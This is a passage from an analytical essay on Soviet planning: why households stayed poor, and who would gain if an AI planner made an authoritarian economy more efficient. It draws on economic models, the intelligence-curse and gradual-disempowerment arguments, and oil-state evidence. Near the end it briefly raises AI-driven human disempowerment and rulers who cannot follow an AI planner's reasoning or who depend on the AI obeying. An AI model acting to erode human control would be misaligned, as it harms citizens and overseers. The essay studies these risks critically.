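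By 1982 Gosplan was trying to introduce methods for comparing different uses of the same resources. If Desai and Martin were right, moving capital and labour to better uses would have raised industrial output by at most about 10 percent. Larger gains would have required factories to reveal what they could do and then work better, which an algorithm alone could not make them do.

### What did households get outside the plan?

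The state's weak control also helped households, who could obtain goods that planners had not meant for them. Stalin feared that his orders would remain on paper, and in practice producers often decided who got what. During rationing in the 1930s and 1940s, illegal markets spread quickly. According to Gregory and Harrison, local officials who had to distribute goods often bargained, traded or stole to get them. Gregory thinks Stalin gave up rationing because it failed to get goods to the workers he wanted to favour.

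The activities of the later second economy, which the economist Gregory Grossman described in an influential 1977 article, affected consumption in different ways. A mechanic who repaired cars in the evening provided a service that would not otherwise have existed. A driver who sold petrol from a state truck raised households' share of output against the leaders' wishes, because the plan had assigned that petrol to industry. But a shop assistant who hid ten coats and sold them at double the price gained at the buyers' expense without adding to the supply of coats.

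For this reason, estimates of the second economy's size don't show how much it raised living standards. Greenslade's figure of somewhat under 10 percent of consumption covers only the legal part. Grossman and Treml surveyed Soviet emigrants and found that urban households had received roughly 30 percent of their income from private sources. The economist Byung-Yeon Kim used official household budget surveys for 1969–90 and found a smaller share. Emigrants were not typical of the population and may have been unusually active in private trade, while people answering a government survey had good reason to hide illegal income, so the true share may lie between the two estimates.

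The benefits were uneven, because a butcher, a driver or a warehouse manager had something to trade, while a pensioner living alone in a city often had no scarce goods, useful contacts or garden. Theft could also hurt people who depended on state supplies. For example, a patient might go without medicine that a hospital employee had sold.

### How much blame does each cause deserve?

The estimates allow a rough comparison of the two causes for the 1970s and 1980s. If output per worker was 25 to 34 percent too low, as Bergson's comparison suggests, closing the gap would have raised output by a third to a half, and household consumption by the same percentage if households' share of output had stayed the same. Giving households the American share of existing output would have raised their consumption by about 10 to 50 percent, depending on which estimate of Soviet output is right.

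Low productivity therefore probably reduced household consumption in these decades at least as much as households' low share of output did. The American comparison may exaggerate the effect of the low share, because Americans consume an unusually large part of their output. The comparison also leaves out some of what Soviet households obtained illegally. But the leaders' priorities caused part of the low productivity. In Ericson's model, for example, putting defence first pushes inefficiency into other sectors. The armed forces also took a disproportionate share of researchers, leaving fewer to improve civilian products. Allen estimates that the arms race could explain at most half of the fall in growth per person after the late 1960s.

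Changes in consumption under Brezhnev also suggest that low output had become the main problem. According to Harrison, output per person rose by about half during his rule, while consumption per person rose by about 70 percent, so households were getting a larger share of output. But three-quarters of both increases came in the first half of the period. When output nearly stopped growing, consumption did too, even though the leaders were spending heavily on food.

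The leaders' priorities mattered much more under Stalin, who moved a large part of output from consumption to investment and the state. The famine of 1932 is an extreme example. Allen estimates that food supplies that year provided 2,022 calories per person per day, almost exactly the same as in 1929, when there was no famine. He concludes that the famine came from how the government distributed food. In their survey of the archives, Gregory and Harrison also mention bad weather and planning mistakes, but the state took a larger share of the grain even as yields collapsed.

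Neither cause explains all of the gap with richer countries, because some of the poverty was inherited. Soviet output per person was only about a fifth of the American level in 1929, soon after planning began, and had risen to a little more than a third by 1973. Under Stalin, the rulers' priorities probably explain most of the poverty that wasn't inherited. By the 1970s, low productivity explained at least half of it and was the main reason living standards had almost stopped rising.

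## Who would gain if an AI planner made a ruler's economy more efficient?

By the 1970s low productivity was a major reason for Soviet poverty, so a better planner would have had a lot to improve. Whether households benefited would have depended on what the leaders did with the extra output. It is uncertain whether AI could plan an economy well.

### Could AI plan an economy?

Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle to planning an economy. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (Samothrakis, 2020) found that ordinary computers could easily plan 50,000 industrial goods and 5,000 final goods, whereas Gosplan kept balances for about 2,000 products. It proposes that factories and citizens report their needs every day and that a computer recalculate the plan overnight. But the paper assumes that everyone involved has an interest in cooperating, and Soviet factory managers often had no such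 interest.

A full plan for a modern economy would be much larger. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, estimates that one of the fastest computers would need about six days to solve a simple version with 10 billion variables. Fixed costs and economies of scale make an exact solution far harder, but markets don't find an exact solution either. Ova thinks the bigger problem is getting truthful information. People show what they value when they choose how to spend limited money, whereas a factory that doesn't have to pay for steel has reason to exaggerate how much it needs. An AI planner could learn from records of past purchases, but if it replaced the market, there would be no new ones. A ruler could keep shops open and study their sales, so this objection is weaker for shoes than for factory machinery.

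*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compared a planner with two simulated markets in invented economies of 150 industries. It gave each a score that combined eleven problems, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and pollution, with lower scores being better. In the test economies, the planner averaged 0.11 and the markets 0.27 and 0.31.

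The comparison favoured the planner, as Fernández Salguero acknowledges. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm assigned to them, and new firms could not enter. The planner could supply every industry and had direct access to local information. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. The study offers a way to test planning against markets, but it does not show that planning would outperform markets in a real economy.

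The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could collect all the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among many people and constantly changing. People discover some of it only by trying things. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise*, applies this argument to the Soviet Union, where planners could run standardised operations but did badly when technology was uncertain, as in computing. Frey also cites language models' low scores on a reasoning test, but the best models now do far better on such tests. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, argue that a planner would have to do something impossible, which is to follow everyone's changing preferences in real time. That may mean no planner could match an ideal market, but a planner would not need to know everyone's preferences to send a Soviet farm the right animal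 feed.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens Hayek's argument because it can record local knowledge and help a headquarters process more of it. In their model of a firm with *N* branches, central control produces more than local control if

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

Here *λ* is how many times more a local manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the branches. *K* is the number of branches headquarters can track, and *α* is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could produce alone. With ten branches and *α* at 0.5, *λ* must exceed about 8 if headquarters can track only two branches, but only 1.6 if it can track all ten. Walmart's headquarters already decides which goods each store will stock.

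But Walmart has competitors, and its customers can leave. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that we can learn much about command economies from a model of firms. He also points out that AI could give branch managers headquarters' expertise, which would make central control less useful.

Gmeiner and Harper, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, think unreliable data would prevent AI from planning as well as a free market. But they accept that an AI planner might meet politically chosen goals with little waste. That could be enough for a ruler, since the planner would only have to do better than the ruler's current officials. It might also help the ruler's projects first, because an order for 1,000 tanks is much easier to specify than the clothes millions of people want.

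### Who gets the extra output?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which the ruler's projects take 40 and citizens get 60. An AI planner then raises output to 125 with the same workers and machines.

| What the ruler does | Ruler's projects | Citizens | Change for citizens, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 40 | 60 | |
| Keeps a fixed target of 40 | 40 | 85 | +42 |
| Keeps both shares fixed | 50 | 75 | +25 |
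| Gives citizens only the consumption floor | 65 | 60 | 0 |

If the ruler takes a share *s* of the extra output, then

citizens' consumption = 60 + 25 × (1 − *s*)

The three cases correspond to *s* = 0, 0.4 and 1.

No long period of Soviet history closely resembles the fixed target. The grain rules of May 1932 came close on paper, because they let peasants sell food at market prices after meeting their delivery quotas, but in practice the state took a larger share of the grain as yields collapsed. A fixed target is also dangerous for citizens when output falls. If output in the example dropped to 75, they would get only 35. Soviet targets tended to rise after a farm or factory exceeded them, so a manager could not count on keeping the surplus. China's later reforms are a closer match. Gmeiner and Harper describe how firms there could sell on a free market after meeting the state's goals.

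In the decades after Stalin, the division of output between households and other uses looks closer to fixed. Between 1950 and 1980, consumption per person grew at about the same rate as output per person. Under Brezhnev, consumption grew somewhat faster than output. If households started with 55 units out of 100, Harrison's growth figures imply that they ended with about 94 out of 150. Other uses took less than a quarter of the extra output, compared with 45 percent if shares had stayed fixed. Much of this growth came from more machinery rather than better planning, but the leaders still had to decide who would benefit from it.

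Stalin's first decade of planning comes closest to the consumption floor. Output rose by about 70 percent between 1928 and 1939, but economists disagree about whether consumption per person rose. If Allen is right that it did, some of the gain reached townspeople, but the peasants who starved did worse than anyone in the table.

Under Gregory's model of worker effort, a selfish ruler may have no reason to share more of the gain, even though better-fed workers produce more. In the invented figures used earlier to illustrate the model, workers who consumed 60 units produced 110, and workers who consumed 70 produced 115. If better planning raises both outputs by a quarter, to 137.5 and 143.75, the extra 10 units of consumption add only 6.25 units of output. Planning would have to more than double output before the ruler gained by raising consumption from 60 to 70.

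### Better goods from fewer resources

Citizens could also benefit from goods that suited them better. In his study of Soviet consumption in 1976, Collier estimated that people would have given up about 12 percent of their budgets to be free to buy what they wanted at official prices. If a planner fixed the mismatch completely, people would be as satisfied with about 53 units as they had been with 60.

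Citizens would gain if the ruler still gave them 60 units, because they would live about as well as they would have on 68 units of the old mix. But the ruler could instead give them 53 units and spend the other 7 on weapons. Citizens would be no worse off than before, so they would have no new reason to protest.

To take the whole saving, the ruler would need to know how satisfied people were. Gmeiner and Harper expect an AI planner to estimate the public's happiness and its support for the regime, much as it would estimate industrial output. Stalin had cruder signs, such as falling productivity or a strike. Better estimates would help a ruler avoid cutting consumption so far that people went hungry and stopped working, but also avoid giving people more than necessary.

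### What if the planner stopped theft and private trade?

Soviet households consumed some goods that the plan had assigned to someone else. Gmeiner and Harper argue that an AI planner would have to detect departures from the plan, and that officials would then stop them. They offer no Soviet evidence for this, but a planner that tracked every delivery could make it much harder to sell petrol from a state truck.

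Suppose the plan had assigned 48 units to the ruler's projects and 52 to citizens, but citizens got 60 because people diverted 8 units from the projects. The table compares what citizens get once output has risen to 125.

| What the ruler does | Citizens if diversion continues | Citizens if the planner stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the original planned target for the projects | 85 | 77 |
| Keeps the original planned shares | 75 | 65 |
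| Gives citizens only what the original plan assigned them | 60 | 52 |

The figures in the first column are based on the assumption that diversion keeps pace with the projects in the second row and stays at 8 units in the other two. In the last row, citizens end up with less than they had before the improvement, even though the economy produces a quarter more. If 60 is the least that will keep them working, the ruler will have to replace the missing 8 units officially. But a ruler who doesn't know how much people relied on theft might cut consumption too far. Even if the ruler replaces all 8 units, people will depend on the state for goods they used to get for themselves, and officials can withhold those goods from anyone who causes trouble.

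Stopping private production would be more wasteful. If the planner stops a mechanic from repairing cars in the evening, the ruler does not get those repairs. A sensible ruler might therefore allow such work, as Soviet leaders usually allowed household plots. Gmeiner and Harper think that an AI-planned economy could allow small private businesses, but that the planner would probably take control of them as they grew.

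Some households would gain from tighter control. Patients would be more likely to get medicine if hospital staff could not sell it, and shoppers would be more likely to find coats if shop assistants could not hide them for customers who paid extra. People would also look for new ways to evade the plan. Gmeiner and Harper expect managers and would-be entrepreneurs to feed the planner false information, because they would have few other ways to get ahead.

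### Would officials want to end shortages?

Officials may have caused some shortages on purpose. Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *Pervasive Shortages under Socialism*, start from the fact that the state took nearly all of a Soviet industry's profits. Managers and ministry officials gained little by selling more at the official price, but when goods were scarce they could collect bribes from buyers. In the model, an industry chooses its output *Q* to maximise

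total bribes = *Q* × (*D*(*Q*) − *P*)

Here *P* is the official price and *D*(*Q*) is the most the last buyer would pay when *Q* units are available. Suppose people would want 100 coats if coats were free, and one fewer for each ruble added to the price.

| Official price, rubles | Coats people want | Coats officials choose to make | Bribe per coat, rubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
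| 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

At a price of 20 rubles, officials make half as many coats as people want and collect 1,600 rubles in bribes. Raising the price to 40 reduces the bribe on each coat, so they make even fewer. Better forecasts of demand would not end this shortage, because the officials want it to continue.

An AI planner could help if it let the ruler set a quota of 80 coats and check that the industry met it. Shleifer and Vishny agree that a high enough quota would end the bribes, unless officials destroyed some of the output. They say this sometimes happened in the Soviet Union. They also doubt that central authorities would try very hard to end the bribes, because senior officials shared in them.

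The theory could explain why cars remained scarce for decades, although the government could have raised their price without hurting the poor. It works less well for other goods. Soviet managers' careers depended mainly on meeting output targets, which gave them a reason to produce more. Leaders kept meat cheap because they feared unrest, so bribes are not needed to explain that decision.

Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *The Politics of Market Socialism*, similarly argue that dictators do not try to maximise social welfare, so even good information would not lead them to use resources efficiently for that purpose. Democratic governments also have political aims, they argue, and socialism gives them control of more resources to pursue those aims. Bardhan and Roemer (1994), in *On the Workability of Market Socialism*, reply that a socialist country could take firms out of state control, and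 that democratic socialism might reduce economic inefficiency better than capitalism. These possibilities would not help citizens whose ruler used an AI planner to keep control of the firms.

An AI planner could therefore stop officials from disobeying the ruler without making the ruler care more about consumers. It might also create a new group of powerful officials. Gmeiner and Harper point out that programmers would have to turn political goals into software, and that the politicians responsible for the results might have to rely on the programmers' explanations.

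### Did Stalin lack information?

In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu doubted that AI could do everything a market does. Even if it could, he wrote, giving a central authority so much power would be a major concern. His example was the famine that, by his figure, killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He argued that Stalin had enough information to avoid the famine but used that information to take as much grain as he could.

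This fits Allen's estimate that food supplies per person in 1932 were about the same as in 1929. Bad weather and planning mistakes also contributed to the famine, so a better planner might have saved some lives if Stalin had wanted it to. But he could also have used it to find grain that peasants had hidden.

Fernández Salguero's simulation shows how much a planner's results depend on its instructions. In the simulation's fuel and transport crisis, the planner left about 8 percent of demand for essential goods unmet, compared with 78 percent for the basic market, mainly because the planner had a rule to supply essential industries first and the market did not. A ruler could put missile factories on the essential list instead of bakeries, and the same software would then supply the missile factories first.

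Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralising economic decisions can concentrate political power. Citizens might therefore gain from an AI planner at first but later find it harder to defend their share.

### How could citizens gain under a selfish ruler?

Citizens could gain the most from better forecasts of shortages, because under the priority principle they bear most of the loss. In Hildebrandt and Staugaard's model, a planner that foresaw and prevented the trouble on the railways would keep households from losing 18 of their 50 units of consumption. Households would benefit even if the ruler cared only about keeping the trains running.

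Shorter queues could help too. Suppose the officials in the coat example are honest but still make only 40 coats at a price of 20 rubles. The last buyer would pay 60 for one, so people will queue until the wait costs them another 40. Ova gives the formula, which goes back to the economist Yoram Barzel:

waiting time = (price that would clear the market − official price) ÷ value of an hour

If an hour is worth 2 rubles to the buyer, the wait is 20 hours. Nobody benefits from those hours, so ending the queue can help the buyer without taking anything from the ruler. A planner could end it by supplying 80 coats. If the ruler instead raises the price from 20 rubles to 60, the buyer saves 20 hours but pays the state another 40 rubles. Pensioners with plenty of time and little money could be worse off.

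Some planning mistakes hurt both the ruler and the citizens. Badly balanced animal feed left less meat for Soviet households and made the government spend more foreign currency on grain. Even a ruler who cared only about building tanks would have reason to correct the feed. But the ruler could then keep meat supplies the same, import less grain and spend the savings on foreign machinery.

Citizens are most likely to keep the benefits that are hard to use for anything else. A missile factory can't use shoes in the right sizes, or the evenings people no longer spend in queues. But a ruler who noticed that people had more free time could make them work longer hours.

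## What if the ruler no longer needs people's work or loyalty?

In the last set of examples, the ruler left citizens at least 60 units of consumption because people who got less might stop working or revolt. That minimum exists only while the ruler needs people. It could fall if machines could do most jobs, including those of soldiers and police.

| Situation | Output | Ruler's projects | Citizens |
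|---|---|---|---|
| Inefficient planner, floor of 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| AI planner, floor still 60 | 125 | 65 | 60 |
| AI planner, floor falls to 45 | 125 | 80 | 45 |

In the last row, the economy produces a quarter more than it did under the inefficient planner, but citizens get a quarter less. They would still get 60 units only if the ruler voluntarily gave up 15.

### Why would a selfish ruler look after anyone?

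Roving bandits take what they can carry and leave, so their victims have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued that a bandit can get more by settling down, keeping other thieves out and taking a regular share as tax. This is the "stationary bandit" that Gregory compared Stalin to. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who defeated a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although warlords taxed them heavily.

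A stationary bandit limits his taxes because people work less when they can keep less. Invented figures show how.

| Tax rate, percent | Output | Ruler gets | Citizens keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 60 | 42 | 18 |

The ruler chooses 50 percent. Citizens would be better off at 30, but even a completely selfish ruler would not go to 70.

He also pays for some things that make people more productive. If he collects a third of any extra income, he gains from building a road that costs him 10 only when it raises national income by more than 30. A road that adds only 20 would still benefit the country, but he won't build it. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

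Stalin found a way to take more than an ordinary tax collector could. According to Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson Is Now Online*, Olson later argued that Stalin kept basic wages very low but took little of what people earned by working harder. Suppose a worker produces 100 units in normal hours and 20 more by working late. A 50 percent tax collects 60 and leaves the worker 10 of the extra 20. A ruler who takes 60 from the first 100 and nothing from the rest also collects 60, but the worker keeps all 20. Being poor also gives the worker more reason to stay late.

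Rulers need soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers. Stalin distrusted professional administrators but could not do without them. Gregory and Harrison report that the Politburo had only about 230 specialists on its staff in the early 1930s, while Gosplan had 900. Stalin once complained that Gosplan's specialists were in charge and turning the Politburo into a court of appeals. Soldiers could also refuse orders, as General Shaposhnikov did at Novocherkassk.

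### How much work can AI do now?

Replacing workers with machines would weaken a ruler's reason to feed them. In the figures used earlier for Gregory's model of worker effort, raising workers' consumption from 50 units to 60 added 15 units of output, 5 more than the extra consumption. If machines take over half the work, and better-fed workers therefore add only half as much output, the same increase adds only 7.5 units, so a selfish ruler stops at 50. If machines do three-quarters of the work, he stops at 40 or lower.

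AI is not yet close to doing all paid work, but it is improving fast. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reports that the best models solved 4.4 percent of a set of real programming problems in 2023 and 49 percent by early 2025. By late 2026, AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots were further behind, so a ruler would still need miners, nurses, train drivers and police.

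### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what they expect if AI does become able to replace most workers and nobody acts to prevent it. Their argument has five steps:

1. States and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than human workers. Companies stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people, because firms that don't will lose to competitors that do.
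3. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and much less on taxes from people's wages.
4. Spending on schools, roads and welfare no longer brings in more revenue, so governments cut it.
5. People who can't earn a living have little to bargain with, and depend on charity from those who control the AI.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that schools won't stay open if nobody with money has a reason to fund them, even though parents may well prefer human teachers. This is a response to people who say that certain jobs, such as teaching, are safe because we will always want humans to do them.

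The Soviet record supports part of the fourth step. Soviet leaders probably favoured education partly because industry and the armed forces needed engineers, and a ruler with AI engineers would not have that reason. The third step would change less in a Soviet-type economy than in a market one. The Soviet state already owned the factories and took most of their profits, so it did not rely mainly on taxing wages, though it still needed people to work in the factories.

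The argument is weaker for democracies, where people could still vote for a share of the output after losing their jobs. Drago and Laine say the outcome is avoidable, and they want stronger democratic institutions and AI that helps people work instead of replacing them.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose out without a selfish ruler. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't function without human work. We rarely notice this dependence on human work because it has always been there.

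If AI replaces human work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. People with no wages have less say in what the economy produces. Governments that get their revenue from AI, and use AI as soldiers and officials, have less to fear from ignoring voters. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for laws that let them replace more.

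In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but have less and less influence over what happens. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy is producing more than ever.

Taxing AI and paying everyone an income would help with poverty, but people would then depend on the government for everything, while the government would no longer depend on them. Soviet officials were in a similar position, since an official who lost his post could also lose his flat and dacha.

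The ruler could lose influence too. Stalin could dismiss Gosplan's specialists when he thought they had too much power. A ruler who could not follow an AI planner's reasoning, and had no human planners left, might have little choice but to approve its plans.

Nobody can test this argument directly, because no country has run without human labour. It also depends on people failing to act over what could be many years. Elections might still work while AI is replacing workers, and voters would have a strong reason to use them.

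### Would a government share the gains or repress people?

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, use a mathematical model to study a government that acts for the owners of machines and other capital. Workers are more likely to revolt when their wages are low compared with what the owners earn. In a simple version of the model,

chance that the government survives = (1/*β*) × (total wages ÷ total income from capital)

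Here *β* measures how much workers hope to gain from a successful revolt. Suppose *β* is 2. If wages are 60 and capital income is 40, the government has a 75 percent chance of surviving. If automation brings both to 50, that chance falls to 50 percent.

The government can slow automation, provide public services that rebels would lose, or repress the workers. Public services become more expensive as automation advances, because workers would lose less in wages by rebelling and the government has to offer them more. Repression costs a fixed share of output. It therefore becomes more attractive as automation advances, and it makes further automation safer for the owners.

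The table shows what happens when machines do nearly all the work and output is 100. The first and last rows use values from one of the paper's examples.

| Government's choice | Owners keep | Chance of survival, percent | Owners' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services, strong threat of revolt (*β* = 2.5) | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Public services, weak threat (*β* = 1.6) | 50 | 94 | 47 |
| Repression | 40 | 95 | 38 |

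When the threat is strong, the owners prefer repression even though it uses up 60 percent of the economy's output. They share only when the threat is weak enough for public services to deal with it. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that as capital grows, its owners may come to prefer overthrowing a democracy to paying its taxes.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that repression costs the same share of output however much the government automates. Repression might cost more if angry unemployed people became harder to control. AI surveillance could instead make it cheaper, which would strengthen the paper's conclusion. The model also describes an economy with private owners and market wages, whereas a ruler with an AI planner could set everyone's consumption directly.

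After Novocherkassk, Soviet leaders imprisoned protesters and also kept food prices low for decades. In the model, adding low food prices to repression has no benefit, because repression alone reduces the risk of revolt to a fixed low level. Soviet leaders could not count on that as long as repression depended on soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

### What happened in oil states?

Oil states are the best real evidence, because their rulers can get rich without most people's work. Some of these rulers still look after their people well. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were extremely poor around 1970, both later earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had a single autocrat for decades.

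| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Oman still spent little on health and education when it first had oil money. Sultan Said, who ruled when oil was discovered in the 1960s, thought education would encourage rebellion. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people." In 1968 he gave 75 percent of the budget to defence, 1.3 percent to health and 0.8 percent to education.

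That year a left-wing uprising in the south became a movement to take over the whole country, and in 1969 a second group formed to organise discontented young people across Oman. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British support. Within days, Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of schoolchildren rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and total public spending more than doubled by 1971. British records show that Qaboos saw rapid development as a way to keep the country stable.

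Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern around the world. When an organised movement seriously threatened to take over an oil-rich state, secondary school enrolment over the next 15 years was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without such a threat. Evidence for primary schools was mixed. They found no consistent improvement when the rebels wanted to form their own country, or when the country had little oil. Rulers seem to have needed both oil money and a threat of being overthrown before they spent more on people.

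This partly contradicts the model of automation and repression, in which a strong threat leads to repression instead of public services. Qaboos paid for both, and in 1975 he was still spending 45 percent of a much larger budget on defence and security. Soviet leaders in the 1970s also had oil money and feared unrest, and they spent some of the money on imported grain.

*The Intelligence Curse* discusses Oman but gives three reasons not to rely on that example: the ruler's incentives don't change, a government that buys people off can later return to repression, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make uprisings hopeless. The third reason is the most serious. The second is less convincing, because Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last, since cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. But that protection, like an uprising, depends on opponents being able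 to organise.

Norway, whose oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen, is generous for a different reason. It was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. That is encouraging for countries that are already democratic when AI arrives, but it is weak evidence of how a dictator would behave.

The comparison with oil could be too gloomy or too hopeful. Many statistical studies find that oil states have worse health and education, but these studies often compare them with countries that have the same income per person. Oil raises income per person, so this method makes oil states look worse than they would against similar countries without oil. The comparison could be too hopeful because oil runs out and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, while rulers with advanced AI might not have those limits.

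### Could a ruler afford to be generous?

If AI makes an economy much larger, a ruler could keep everyone comfortable with a very small share of its output. The table shows the share needed to give citizens the 60 units they consumed under the inefficient planner, or ten times as much.

| Total output | Share needed for 60 units, percent | Share needed for 600 units, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 48 | more than the total |
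| 1,000 | 6 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 6 |

With an output of 10,000, a ruler who neither feared people nor needed their work, but cared about them only slightly, could make them ten times richer and still have 94 percent of the output left.

This is a good reason for hope, but it requires the ruler to care at least a little. Equatorial Guinea's government could have afforded far better health care than it provided. Rulers can also find uses for almost any amount of wealth. Olson pointed out that rulers' palaces cost a country much less than their pursuit of military power, prestige and territory, and gave the Soviet Union as an example. Land and energy might remain scarce even if machines made most other goods cheap.

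The Soviet case gives this argument little support. Output grew quickly in the 1930s, yet millions starved. After 1950 households did share in growth, but the leaders still needed them as workers, so we can't tell how much of that was generosity.

Soviet history offers somewhat better evidence that rulers may provide things out of belief or for prestige. Low rents and secure jobs partly reflected the leaders' belief in socialism, and Khrushchev wanted to match American meat and milk consumption partly to show that his system was better. But these motives protected only some things. Leaders with the same beliefs did not save peasants from famine in 1932, and the desire for prestige also led them to spend money on rockets.

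### Would rivals or plotters restrain the ruler?

Rivalry between states could use up the gains from AI before they reach citizens. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. The Soviet case supports this worry, since Soviet leaders kept military spending high even as growth slowed. Some of that spending reflected their own ambitions, though, so peace with other countries would not necessarily have freed all of it for households.

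Rivalry between states has also helped ordinary people, because states that needed healthy soldiers and skilled workers had reason to feed and educate their people. AI could remove that reason too. Foreign governments can also pressure a ruler directly, as Britain did when it helped replace Sultan Said, but a ruler with a strong AI-run army might be able to ignore them.

Finally, AI could make dictators less secure. A ruler who replaced thousands of officers and officials with AI would depend on the few people who ran it, and on the AI obeying orders. Anyone who gained control of the system could take power without winning over the army. Khrushchev's own colleagues removed him in 1964, which supports the idea that a dictator's colleagues can be more dangerous to him than crowds.

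It is less clear that this would help citizens. In Olson's theory, a ruler who expects to lose power soon has more reason to seize what is available and less to invest in the country. The person who takes over might be kinder, as Qaboos was in Oman, but Qaboos also faced an uprising, and a new ruler with automated police might not face one.
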